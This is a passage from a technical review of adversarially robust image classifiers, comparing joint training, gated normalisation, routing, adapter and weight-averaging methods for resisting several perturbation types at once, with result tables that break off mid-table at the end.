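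A network can become more robust to noise without becoming less robust to fog. AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations originally chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, improved results on nearly all the corruptions. This suggests that much of the conflict between corruptions comes from narrow training rather than from the images. The evidence is less relevant to attacks, since a network can do well on random fog and still fail on fog that an attacker has optimised. In the ImageNet experiments of Kang and colleagues, L2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except adversarial fog.

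### Joint models in 2026

Networks trained against L∞ attacks still transfer poorly to other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard against several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms is 12.3 points below their L∞ accuracy, and their accuracy against the worst norm is 23.5 points below it. L1 attacks are consistently the most damaging to the L∞-trained networks.

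Joint training continues to improve. Zhang and Wang combine several expert networks and choose which ones to use based on the input. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes to CIFAR-10's ten, their union accuracy against L1, L2 and L∞ noise is 18.2%, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier joint methods. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it is 39.7%, versus 37.5% and 35.8%. On CIFAR-10, *S2O* adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's joint method, and reports the best union accuracy so far for an 18-layer network at two sets of budgets.

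These comparisons show which joint method is best, but measuring how much robustness joint training loses requires specialists with the same architecture, data and budgets. Croce and Hein's 2022 joint model fell short of such specialists by an average of 5.4 points. Tramèr and Boneh found similar shortfalls in 2019, with smaller budgets and two norms instead of three.

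## The case that weak attacks and poor optimisation cause the tradeoff

A joint model that scores about five points below the specialists may be the best one possible, or only the best that its training could find. Training can miss a better model. In Kang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, an L1 specialist beat the joint model against both L∞ and L1 noise. Adversarial training also relies on the perturbations an attack finds, which may not be the worst ones. If the attack misses harmful perturbations, a network can lower its training loss without becoming robust, and the clearest example of this is on MNIST.

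### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained a small MNIST network against L∞, L1 and L2 perturbations together, with budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2. Models trained against only one of these types scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% against that type. The no-tradeoff references are therefore 80.5% for average robust accuracy and 71.8% for union accuracy. The joint model trained with the "max" strategy reached only 63.4% and 52.4%. These scores are 17 and 19 points below the references, a gap several times as large as that of the joint models on CIFAR-10.

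They traced part of this failure to the network's first layer. In the L∞ specialist, nearly all the filters in that layer have tiny weights, but three have a single large weight each. Such a filter responds to one pixel value x, and its output is one of

α · max(0, x − 0.3)

α · max(0, x − 0.7)

where α is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. L∞ noise can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, which leaves both outputs at zero, and can lower a white pixel only to 0.7. The noise therefore almost never switches one of these filters on or off.

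L1 and L2 attackers can cross the thresholds. An L2 budget of 2 is enough to raise 40 black pixels to 0.31, and an L1 budget of 10 is enough to raise 32. But the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise, because it is zero while a pixel is below 0.3 and the filter's output is constant. As the perturbation grows, the loss follows a staircase, flat at first and then suddenly higher. L∞ attacks avoid this problem because they stay on one step, where the gradients are accurate.

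Attacks that use only the network's outputs, not its gradients, reveal the masking. They are normally weaker than gradient-based attacks, as the rows for the L1 and L2 specialists show.

| MNIST model (accuracy, %) | L1, gradient-based | L1, gradient-free | L2, gradient-based | L2, gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ specialist | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 |
| L1 specialist | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 69.7 |
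| L2 specialist | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| Joint model, "max" strategy | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 |

The L∞ specialist does better against the gradient-based L2 attack than the L2 specialist, although it never trained on L2 noise, so the L2 specialist would have had a lower training loss if it had learned thresholds. The solution it found instead was more robust. Weak attacks and poor optimisation are therefore separate faults, and fixing the optimisation without strengthening the attacks can make a network less robust.

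The joint models also learn thresholds because these help against L∞ noise, and the thresholds mask gradients for L1 and L2 attacks. But masking can't directly explain the whole shortfall. The "max" model also falls short against L∞ noise, where its 71.7% accuracy is 19.4 points below the L∞ specialist's and there is no sign of masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks and extending certified defences to several perturbation types, but expect both to be resource-intensive.

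### The sparse L1 attack

L1 attacks are hard to run even when the gradients are informative. The steepest L1 step changes only one value, so an attack of 20 such steps can alter at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. SLIDE, the L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh used in training, changes many values per step, or about 31 if it selects the top 1%.

When a step takes the perturbation over the L1 budget, SLIDE moves it to the nearest point of the L1 ball. This projection shrinks every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. With a budget of 0.8, for instance, the perturbation (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) becomes (0.55, 0.25, 0). The perturbation therefore stays concentrated on the values that matter most.

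On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the steepest L1 step did. It also beat Kang and colleagues' L1 attack, whose step size at step k is proportional to 1/k. Tramèr and Boneh think this schedule puts too much weight on the first few steps. However, SLIDE doesn't overcome gradient masking, because it can't rank pixels whose gradients are all zero.

Training with a poor L1 attack can leave a specialist model, as well as a joint one, with little L1 robustness. Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 L1 specialist kept 69.1% accuracy against the attack used in its training, but 8.4% against a gradient-free attack and 7.9% against all L1 attacks together. Its training attack changed between 5 and 20 values per step, which is less than 0.7% of the image and a much narrower range than SLIDE's. That may explain the failure, but the same L1 steps worked well in joint training.

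### Multi steepest descent

With the "max" strategy, three attacks search separately, and the trainer compares them only at the end. Maini and colleagues argue that each search is short-sighted because it ignores perturbations that the other norms allow. Their alternative, multi steepest descent, is a single attack that reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Start from a perturbation of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
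3. For each of the three norms, take the steepest step and go back to the nearest point of that norm's ball. This gives three candidates.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss.
5. Repeat from step 2, 50 times on CIFAR-10 or 100 times on MNIST.

The perturbation can switch between norms during the attack, but it always ends inside one of the three balls. Because all three candidates use the same gradient, training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary adversarial training, compared with three times as much for "max" and "avg".

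The table shows Maini and colleagues' results at the usual budgets. The last column gives the union accuracy that Croce and Hein later measured on the same networks with stronger attacks.

| Joint training (robust accuracy, %) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Union, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, "avg" | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| MNIST, "max" | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 20.3 |
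| MNIST, multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, "avg" | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10, "max" | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 41.4 |

On MNIST, multi steepest descent improved union accuracy by 16 points over the best simple combination, with the same network and data. The simpler strategies were also hard to tune. When Maini and colleagues trained each method with many combinations of step sizes, only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, and "avg" was even more sensitive to step size. About 40% of the multi steepest descent runs exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% when the test used only gradient-based attacks, so most of the failures involved gradient masking.

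The researchers had to strengthen the L1 attack artificially to get usable results from the simple strategies on MNIST. They raised the L1 budget from 10 to 12 in training, gave "max" more restarts of the L1 attack, and stopped its training after four epochs, or passes through the training data, because further training favoured L∞ robustness. With multi steepest descent, they could restore the balance by changing the relative step sizes, which also reduced the number of threshold filters. They caution that the number of these filters doesn't reliably predict how robust a network is.

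Although weak attacks in training can create a tradeoff, weak attacks in testing or a weak specialist can hide one. The CIFAR-10 joint model seems almost to have avoided the tradeoff when compared with the specialists of Maini and colleagues. Its accuracy is 2.7 points below their L∞ specialist's, 2.7 above their L2 specialist's and 45 above their L1 specialist's, but the L1 specialist's training failed. Under Croce and Hein's stronger attacks, the joint model's accuracy was 43.1% against L∞ noise, 64.5% against L2 and 46.5% against L1. Croce and Hein's own specialists, which use a similar 18-layer network, are ahead by 5.0, 4.2 and 13.0 points respectively.

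Multi steepest descent's advantage over "max" on CIFAR-10 also disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained both methods, with "max" reaching a union accuracy of 44.0% and multi steepest descent 43.9%. The earlier 12-point gap probably came mostly from how Maini and colleagues had trained the "max" model, for which they reduced the L2 budget from 0.5 to 0.3. This supports the claim that training details matter a great deal, but not that multi steepest descent is the important one.

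A comparison at the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets of Tramèr and Boneh is more favourable. With the same kind of wide network, multi steepest descent had 66.8% accuracy against L∞ noise and 65.3% against L1 noise. Its average of 66.1% closed over two fifths of the gap between the original "max" model (64.1%) and the no-tradeoff reference (68.6%). However, Maini and colleagues ran their attacks without restarts here, believing that Tramèr and Boneh had done the same, whereas Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues found that restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so some or all of the improvement may come from the easier test.

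Another of their experiments suggests that training against an additional perturbation type doesn't always reduce robustness to the others. When they removed L2 steps from training on MNIST, accuracy fell by two points against gradient-based L2 attacks and by about one point against L1 and L∞ attacks, so the L2 steps had slightly helped with the other two norms.

### Fine-tuning on the two extreme norms

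Croce and Hein go further and leave out L2 attacks altogether, because at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls contains the L2 ball. They call their method extreme norms adversarial training. It runs only one attack on each batch of images, so it costs about as much as training a specialist. The probability of choosing L∞ is

e∞ / (e1 + e∞)

where e1 and e∞ are the network's recent error rates under the two attacks. For a network that fails on 52% of images under L∞ noise and 92% under L1 noise, the rule chooses L1 about 64% of the time.

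The perturbations that "max" and multi steepest descent selected during training support this shortcut. Both methods could use L2 perturbations but almost never did. They used L∞ perturbations most often, three to four times as often as L1 perturbations.

The method works quickly on a network that is already robust to one norm. Croce and Hein started with a network trained against L∞ noise, which had 48.1% accuracy against L∞ noise and 7.7% against L1 noise. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised L1 accuracy to 48.7% and union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, but lowered L∞ accuracy by 3.8 points. The "max" strategy also reached 42.2% union accuracy in three epochs but took about three times as long.

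The starting network affects the result. Training an undefended network for three epochs gave a union accuracy of only 29.8%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. After fifteen epochs, union accuracy was 40.0%, still lower than the L∞ specialist's after three. The architecture, data and attacks were the same, so this difference comes from optimisation.

The choice of specialist affects the balance between norms more than the average. Three epochs of further training from an L1 specialist gave 40.5% accuracy against L∞ noise and 55.3% against L1 noise. Starting from the L∞ specialist gave 44.3% and 48.7%. Neither result is better on both, as one would expect if the two kinds of robustness compete, though three epochs may be too few to erase the effect of earlier training.

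Croce and Hein also applied the method to much larger networks, including one of the most L∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its L∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points to 54.3%. When they fine-tuned the same network against L1 noise alone, it reached 70.2% against L1 noise, compared with 58.3% for the jointly fine-tuned version. On ImageNet, one network reached a union accuracy of 26.7% after a single epoch, but its accuracy against L∞ noise fell by 5.3 points.

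MNIST is again different. Since the convex hull there doesn't contain the usual L2 ball, Croce and Hein started from an L2 specialist and increased the L∞ and L1 training budgets to 0.33 and 14. Their best network had a union accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 48.7% for multi steepest descent under the same attacks. Over repeated runs, this method averaged 60.6% against L∞ noise, 65.9% against L2 and 63.8% against L1, while the specialists scored 90.0%, 70.7% and 77.2%. Averaged over the three norms, the joint model is 15.9 points below the no-tradeoff reference, and almost two thirds of the total loss is in L∞ robustness. Better training has more than doubled union accuracy since the "max" model of Maini and colleagues, but the joint model is still far less robust than the specialists.

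### RAMP

Jiang and Singh observed that fine-tuning can destroy a network's existing robustness. A network trained for L∞ robustness lost much of it after one epoch of training on L1 noise, and extreme-norm training also caused a substantial loss. Their method, RAMP, adds a penalty to preserve existing robustness.

RAMP works on L∞ and L1, the two norms that conflict most at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Jiang and Singh choose this pair because they believe the L∞ and L1 balls have the largest volumes, but by the standard volume formulas, the L1 ball is smaller than both the L2 and L∞ balls at these budgets. The losses during fine-tuning justify the choice better.

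For each batch, RAMP does the following:

1. It attacks every image twice, once with L∞ noise and once with L1 noise.
2. It calculates the ordinary training loss on whichever version has the higher loss, as in the "max" strategy.
3. It finds the images that the network still classifies correctly under L∞ noise.
4. On those images, it adds a penalty for any difference between the probabilities that the network assigns to the two attacked versions.

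The total loss is

ℓ = ℓ_max + λ · ℓ_KL

where ℓ_max is the loss from step 2, ℓ_KL is the penalty from step 4 and λ sets its weight. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It encourages the network to withstand L1 noise on the same images on which it already withstands L∞ noise. This can raise union accuracy by making the failures overlap, even if robustness to each norm stays the same.

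After one epoch of fine-tuning, RAMP's union accuracy on the training images was 14 points higher than that of extreme-norm training and 28 points higher than that of training on L1 noise alone. Differences after so little training reflect how fast a method forgets more than its final accuracy.

A second part of RAMP tries to recover accuracy on unperturbed images. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on unperturbed images and another on attacked ones, starting from the same weights. It then compares the weight changes in the two copies layer by layer, and adds the useful part of the change from unperturbed images to the change from attacked ones. Jiang and Singh based this on an experiment in which 50 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training improved accuracy on both unperturbed and L∞-attacked images. The two kinds of accuracy evidently conflict less than one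 might expect from training on attacked images alone.

RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6% on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network trained from scratch, and up to 53.3% by fine-tuning larger networks. On ImageNet it reached up to 29.1%. These are improvements, but the 44.6% is only 0.6 points above Croce and Hein's "max" model from 2022, and 3.5 points below the union reference from their specialists.

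### A bandit method for 21 attacks

With more perturbation types, running every attack on every image becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues consider 21 attacks: noise in the three norms and 18 "semantic" attacks, such as fog, blur, JPEG compression and wood-grain patterns. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between the best machine so far and machines that need more testing.

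Before designing the method, they fine-tuned an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on individual attacks, for three epochs each, and measured how its robust accuracy changed against each test attack. The changes for all pairs of training and test attacks in the paper's main text add up to −35.5 percentage points, and those in a fuller version with eleven attacks add up to −157.8, so the training lowered robust accuracy more than it raised it.

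In the fuller matrix, training on L1, L∞ and L2 noise gave total gains of 58, 30 and 20 points across the eleven attacks, and training on Gabor noise, the striped texture, gave 71. Training on JPEG compression lost 99 points and training on wood-grain patterns lost 119. The effects are also asymmetric. L∞ training raised L2 accuracy by 7.7 points, but L2 training lowered L∞ accuracy by 10.5. Norm-bounded training mostly helps against semantic attacks, but semantic training seldom helps against norm-bounded ones.

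The fine-tuning was sequential, so these numbers don't isolate a conflict between attacks. The paper's description implies that each stage began with the network left by the previous one. If so, each row mixes two effects. Resisting a new attack may require features that make the network vulnerable to the others, or the network may lose its earlier robustness because training no longer includes the earlier attacks. Kamath and colleagues saw the second effect when they trained a network on noise and rotations one after the other, and it kept only the robustness it learned last.

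The order of the stages could also produce some of the asymmetry. The matrix lists the three norms first. If training followed that order, the norm-bounded stages started from a well-trained network with little semantic robustness to lose, and the semantic stages then had more norm-bounded robustness to erase. Restoring the original network before each stage would remove this problem. Three epochs of training against the "pixel" attack lowered robustness to that same attack, which points to unstable training rather than conflict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early phase of fine-tuning is unstable and that more epochs might help.

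Their theoretical explanation is parameter drift, meaning that the weights move too far from values that worked for earlier attacks. Suppose a network has trained on one attack and now trains on a second, which changes its weights by Δθ. Let R be the average loss under the two attacks. For small changes, Wang and colleagues derive the approximate bound

change in R ≤ −‖∇R‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos ψ + ½ · λ · ‖Δθ‖²

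Here ∇R is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between it and the gradient for the second attack, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The average loss is sure to fall if ψ is below 90 degrees and

‖Δθ‖ < 2 · ‖∇R‖ · cos ψ / λ

For example, with ‖∇R‖ = 1, cos ψ = 0.5 and λ = 10, the limit is 0.1. A change of 0.05 lowers the average loss by at least 0.0125, while a change of 0.2 could raise it by 0.1.

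If training on the first attack had fully converged, the gradient of that attack's loss would be close to zero, and the average gradient would point the same way as the second attack's. The first steps on the second attack would then lower the average loss, and harm would come only from continuing too long, which fits the drift explanation. But the bound also allows for real conflict, which would appear as a wide angle ψ, and Wang and colleagues don't report measurements of the angle or the curvature that could distinguish drift from conflict.

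Calibrated Adversarial Sampling limits drift by choosing a new attack at every training step. It is more likely to choose an attack if the loss under that attack has fallen quickly in recent steps, and if losses under other attacks also fell while that attack was in use. A bonus for rarely chosen attacks keeps the estimates up to date.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The overall average weights the norm-bounded and semantic groups equally. PCGrad computes the gradients for all attacks at every step and removes the parts that conflict. Times are averages over three datasets.

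| Training (robust accuracy, %) | Norm-bounded | Semantic | Overall | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original L∞-robust network | 31.1 | 35.9 | 33.5 | – |
| Random choice of attack | 53.8 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 2,387 |
| Fixed cycle through the attacks | 54.0 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 2,375 |
| All attacks, averaged | 53.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, PCGrad | 53.8 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 47,824 |
| Calibrated Adversarial Sampling | 52.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 2,408 |

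The bandit method nearly matches PCGrad in a twentieth of the time, but the fixed cycle is more informative about the cause of the tradeoff. It also trains on attacks sequentially, but it returns to each one repeatedly, and it raised overall robustness by almost 18 points. Much of the damage in the matrix therefore looks like forgetting that regular training on each attack prevents.

Some competition between attack types remains. When Wang and colleagues increased the weight of each norm-bounded attack from 1 to 12, accuracy against those attacks rose from 50.4% to 53.2%, while accuracy against semantic attacks fell from 53.0% to 49.2%. The five training methods finish within a point of each other overall, which could mean that they are close to a real limit or that they share a weakness. Without specialists for all 21 attacks to compare against, we can't tell how much robustness joint training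 loses.

### How much of the gap better training closes

Croce and Hein's experiments allow a comparison with specialists for the three norms on CIFAR-10. All the networks in the table have the same 18-layer architecture and were trained on the same images.

| Joint training (robust accuracy, %) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Average | Below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 5.4 |
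| Multi steepest descent | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 5.4 |
| "Avg" | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 5.0 |
| Extreme norms, from the beginning | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 4.6 |
| L∞ specialist, then 15 epochs of extreme norms | 44.9 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 55.5 | 3.3 |
| No-tradeoff reference | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 0 |

Defenders of joint training can point to the fifth row, where a better training recipe reduced the average shortfall from 5.4 to 3.3 points with no change in capacity or data. At least part of the original gap was therefore not inherent. L1 accuracy was still rising between the tenth and fifteenth epochs. Since each improved recipe has recovered some robustness, defenders can reasonably expect the next one to recover more.

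The remaining loss is uneven, however. The fine-tuned network slightly outperforms the L2 specialist, but it trails the L∞ specialist by 3.2 points against L∞ noise and the L1 specialist by 7.4 points against L1 noise. Its L∞ accuracy had stopped improving by the fifth epoch. Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to L∞ noise conflicts with robustness to L1 noise on artificial data, but a training method that handles these two norms badly would produce the same pattern.

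Better recipes can improve specialists too. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L1 specialist on L2 noise for three epochs, and it reached 69.8% accuracy against L2 noise, compared with 68.7% for the specialist trained on L2 noise from the start. The fifteen-epoch model also had more training than the reference specialists, so a fair comparison would give them the same extra training. No recipe has yet produced a joint model that matches equally well-trained specialists against both L∞ and L1 noise at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

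## The case that capacity, architecture and data cause the tradeoff

A joint model can fall short of the specialists even when the attacks are strong and the optimisation works. Its network may be too small to hold the features that both kinds of robustness need, or its training set may contain too few images to learn them from. If so, a large enough network with enough data would match each specialist on the perturbation type it was trained on.

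A researcher could test this by measuring how far a joint model falls short of the average reference when it and the specialists have the same architecture, images, recipe and budgets. If the hypothesis is right, this shortfall should fall to zero as the network and the dataset grow. A shortfall that grows, or levels off above zero over a wide range of sizes, would count against it. Higher scores for the joint model aren't enough to support the hypothesis, because larger networks and more data also improve the specialists.

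Too little capacity and too little data should also cause different failures. A network that is too small can't classify all its training images correctly under attack, while one trained on too few images can, but fails on new ones.

### Joint models that fit every training image

Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 models fit the second description. Both reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the network was large enough to resist L∞ and L1 attacks on the whole training set.

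The "max" model's accuracy dropped by 34.3 points from training to test for L∞ noise and by 37.5 points for L1 noise. The specialists' accuracy dropped by at most 29.0 and 33.8 points, assuming they also reached 100% in training. The "max" model's shortfall against the specialists therefore arises entirely in generalising to new images. The tests used longer attacks than training did, which may explain some of each drop, but this applies to the specialists too.

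More data is the obvious way to improve poor generalisation. A network trained on few images can memorise the labels for each image and the inputs close to it, but with many images it does better to learn features that recur across them. Theorists have also used a distribution similar to Tramèr and Boneh's artificial one to show that robust classification can require more examples than ordinary classification.

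However, a network could also fit every training image if the conflict were inherent. For example, no classifier exceeds 50% average robust accuracy on the artificial distribution with 10,000 weak coordinates. Two random inputs from it are typically about 141 apart in L2 norm, while the allowed L∞ noise has an L2 norm of at most 4 and the L1 noise at most 2. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would therefore resist both attacks on its whole training set. Its average robust accuracy on new inputs would still be at most 50%, however many examples it had stored.

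Limited capacity could still cause the tradeoff even when a network fits its training set, because a rule that works on new images may need a larger network than memorising 50,000 training images does.

### Separate normalisation for each perturbation type

If the perturbation types compete for the same weights, giving each type some parameters of its own should reduce the shortfall. The network must then identify the perturbation type in each input, and an attacker can try to make it misclassify that type.

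Tramèr and Boneh proposed a two-specialist classifier for CIFAR-10 that recognises rotated images by their black edges. It would average 76.8% across L∞ noise and rotations, compared with 73.0% for their best joint model. The 3.8-point gap can't be inherent in the data. The joint model may have too little capacity, since the proposed classifier contains two complete networks, or training may have failed to find the black-edge rule.

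The proposed classifier could have a union accuracy from 53.5% to 71.0%, depending on how much the specialists' failures overlap. It would probably do very badly against combined attacks, because a slight shift creates black pixels and sends the image to the rotation specialist, which has 0.0% accuracy against L∞ noise at the full budget.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, keep most weights shared and separate only the normalisation. Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales each feature x using its mean μ and variance σ² over many images:

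x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ξ) + β

Here γ and β are learned, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues give each such layer four branches, one each for unperturbed images, L1 noise, L2 noise and L∞ noise. Each branch has its own statistics, and during training each kind of image goes through its own branch. A small gate network in each layer learns to predict the image's type. At test time, the layer averages the four outputs, weighted by the gate's confidence in each type.

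They justify the design by arguing that the perturbation types produce different distributions of images. For a linear classifier, they prove that the Wasserstein distance between these distributions, a measure of how far one must move to match the other, is positive. But their proof assumes that each attack shifts every image of a class by the same amount, so the distance is the length of the difference between two shifts. This is positive even if the distributions overlap almost completely, so it doesn't show that a gate can recognise the perturbation type. In practice, the first gate of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network recognised 80% to 89% of each kind of image, and the last gate recognised 63% to 69%.

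The table gives their results for that network at the usual budgets.

| Training (robust accuracy, %) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ specialist | 42.1 | 50.3 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| L2 specialist | 19.3 | 51.0 | 34.2 | 19.0 |
| L1 specialist | 0.0 | 1.1 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Joint, multi steepest descent | 38.0 | 58.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 |
| Joint, gated normalisation | 49.9 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 48.7 |

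The gated network beats every specialist on the specialist's own perturbation type, and its average accuracy of 58.8% is 20 points above the no-tradeoff reference of 38.5%. This is partly because the specialists are poor. The L1 specialist keeps 70.3% accuracy against projected gradient descent but only 22.4% against a stronger L1 attack, and an ordinary joint model beats the L2 specialist on L2 noise.

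The gated network's own scores also look too high. A one-step L∞ attack left it with 56.0% accuracy, while a ten-step attack with momentum left 72.9% and 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent left 58.1%. Longer attacks should do more damage, so this suggests gradient masking. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 50.9%, but none of its four component attacks alone got below 58.9%, so each component failed on many images where another succeeded. One comparison network's reported accuracy is 40.8% under AutoAttack but 14.5% under one of AutoAttack's components, and these figures can't both be right if the attacks ran on the same images.

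In the first of two attacks designed for the gates, Liu and colleagues perturbed images so that the gates would mistake the perturbation type. It misled many of the gates, and the first gate's accuracy on L1 examples fell from 85.2% to 48.2%. The network still classified 71% to 73% of the images correctly, more than under ordinary projected gradient descent (58.5% to 69.5%, depending on the norm). Withstanding an attack that does less damage than the standard one is little evidence of robustness. A stronger version would use perturbations that both mislead the gates about the type and change the network's predicted label.

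In the second test, the attacker chose by hand which branch to attack. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 59.2% and 61.3% for L∞ noise. But this test again used only projected gradient descent, under which accuracy is about nine points higher than under AutoAttack.

Choosing the correct branch by hand at test time shows how well shared weights can do when the network doesn't have to recognise the type of input. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) tried this with video classifiers and found that the resulting network had the second-highest accuracy on each of five kinds of input, mostly close to the specialist's. Sharing the other weights evidently reduced accuracy only slightly in this test. However, the network had information about the attack that a real defender wouldn't have, like the conditional network that received the attacker's budget as an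 input.

### Sending each input to a specialist

A designer can avoid sharing weights by training a separate model for each perturbation type, along with a classifier that predicts the type and selects the matching model. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced such a system, PROTECTOR, in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it outperformed earlier joint training methods by more than 5% against the union of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

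An attacker who knows the design must use one perturbation to fool both the classifier that identifies the perturbation type and the specialist that then classifies the image. Maini and colleagues prove that these goals conflict. For example, the attacker would disguise L1 noise as L∞ noise by spreading it over many pixel values. But at the usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10, spreading it evenly changes each value by only 0.004, an eighth of the change the L∞ specialist was trained to resist. Concentrating the noise on a few values does more damage to the L∞ specialist but makes the noise easier to recognise as L1.

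This conflict makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out, since an intermediate perturbation might mislead both stages on some images. The system is also built for attackers who use one type at a time, so it has no specialist for a mixture of noise and rotation.

Routing can't help on Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, because no classifier can tell which group of coordinates the attacker reversed. Maini and colleagues show that inputs attacked in different ways can be told apart on their own artificial task, but this result must depend on data or attacks that differ from those in Tramèr and Boneh's proof.

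A router and its specialists together form one classifier, so if they withstood the strongest attacks as well as the specialists do separately, the conflict could not be inherent in the data. A 5% gain over earlier joint models is a much weaker result, and the system uses several times as many weights as a single network. The gain fits the capacity hypothesis but doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of routing.

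Other designs mix the specialists' answers instead of choosing one. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a gate to weight several expert networks for each input, including experts for bad weather and image transformations as well as attacks. Adding a perturbation type requires only a new expert and some further training of the gate. Zhang and Wang's more recent mixture of experts raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only to 18.2%, so joint robustness remains difficult on harder data even with this kind of added capacity.

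### Low-rank adapters

Adapters add far fewer parameters than complete specialists. Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, leave a trained network's weights unchanged and train a small addition for each attack type. If a layer has a weight matrix W with u rows and v columns, the adapted layer uses

W + A·B

where A is u by r, B is r by v, and r is small. For a layer with 768 rows and columns and r = 8, the adapter has 12,288 parameters, while W has 589,824.

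Neddo and colleagues tested adapters on traffic-sign classifiers built on vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The adapters cut trained parameters by 99.7% and raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 24%. Because separately trained adapters can interfere with each other, the researchers trained each new one with the earlier ones in place, then added them all together.

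Once the adapters are added, every input goes through the same combined weights, so no perturbation type has its own parameters at test time. The method is closer to fine-tuning on one attack after another, with a limit on how far each stage can change the network.

The training also assumes that the attacker moves first, because it uses perturbations calculated on the unpatched network and doesn't update them as the adapter changes. Neddo and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem in support, but the theorem requires perturbations that are worst for the network's current weights. An attacker who knows the design can calculate new perturbations on the patched network, and the training doesn't prepare the network for them.

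### Averaged weights and shared teaching

Several methods combine specialists without making the final network larger. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, average the weights of networks trained against different norms. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two specialists, the combined network or "soup" uses

θ = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂

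The earlier example with Gaussian classes shows how this can work for linear classifiers. The L∞ specialist used only the strong coordinate, with weights (1, 0, …, 0), and the L1 specialist used all coordinates equally, with weights (1, 1, …, 1). Adding 90% of the first weight vector to 10% of the second gives (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which is proportional to the class mean. The combined classifier averaged 91.9% across L∞ and L1 noise, while each specialist averaged about 77%.

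No calculation this simple exists for deep networks, but Croce and colleagues found that model soups, which combine the weights of several networks, can resist attacks in all the norms without joint training on all of them. Changing the proportions of the networks in a soup trades robustness to one norm smoothly for robustness to another. Some soups were more robust to a norm than the network specialized for it.

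A soup is the same size as each of its specialists, so its gains can't come from extra capacity. It also has no gate for an attack to target, and standard attacks work on it as they do on any other network. Some soups beat a specialist on its own norm, so that specialist wasn't the best possible network for the norm, and a no-tradeoff reference based on it would be too low.

*Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) instead combines specialists during training, by training one network for each perturbation type alongside a generalist. Each specialist is penalized for misclassifying attacked images and for giving answers that differ from the other networks' answers on the unperturbed versions. This passes the specialists' robustness to the generalist without adding parameters, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods that only add attacked images to the training data. If so, something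 other than capacity limited those earlier methods.

### Larger networks at fixed budgets

Few experiments vary only the size of the network. Liu and colleagues come close, because they trained specialists and joint models on CIFAR-10 with three architectures at the same budgets. The architectures range from ResNet-20, with about 0.3 million weights, to WRN-28-10, with about 36 million. Because the L1 and L2 specialists were poor, only the L∞ comparison is useful. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with each joint model's shortfall from the L∞ specialist in brackets.

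| Training (L∞ accuracy, %) | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
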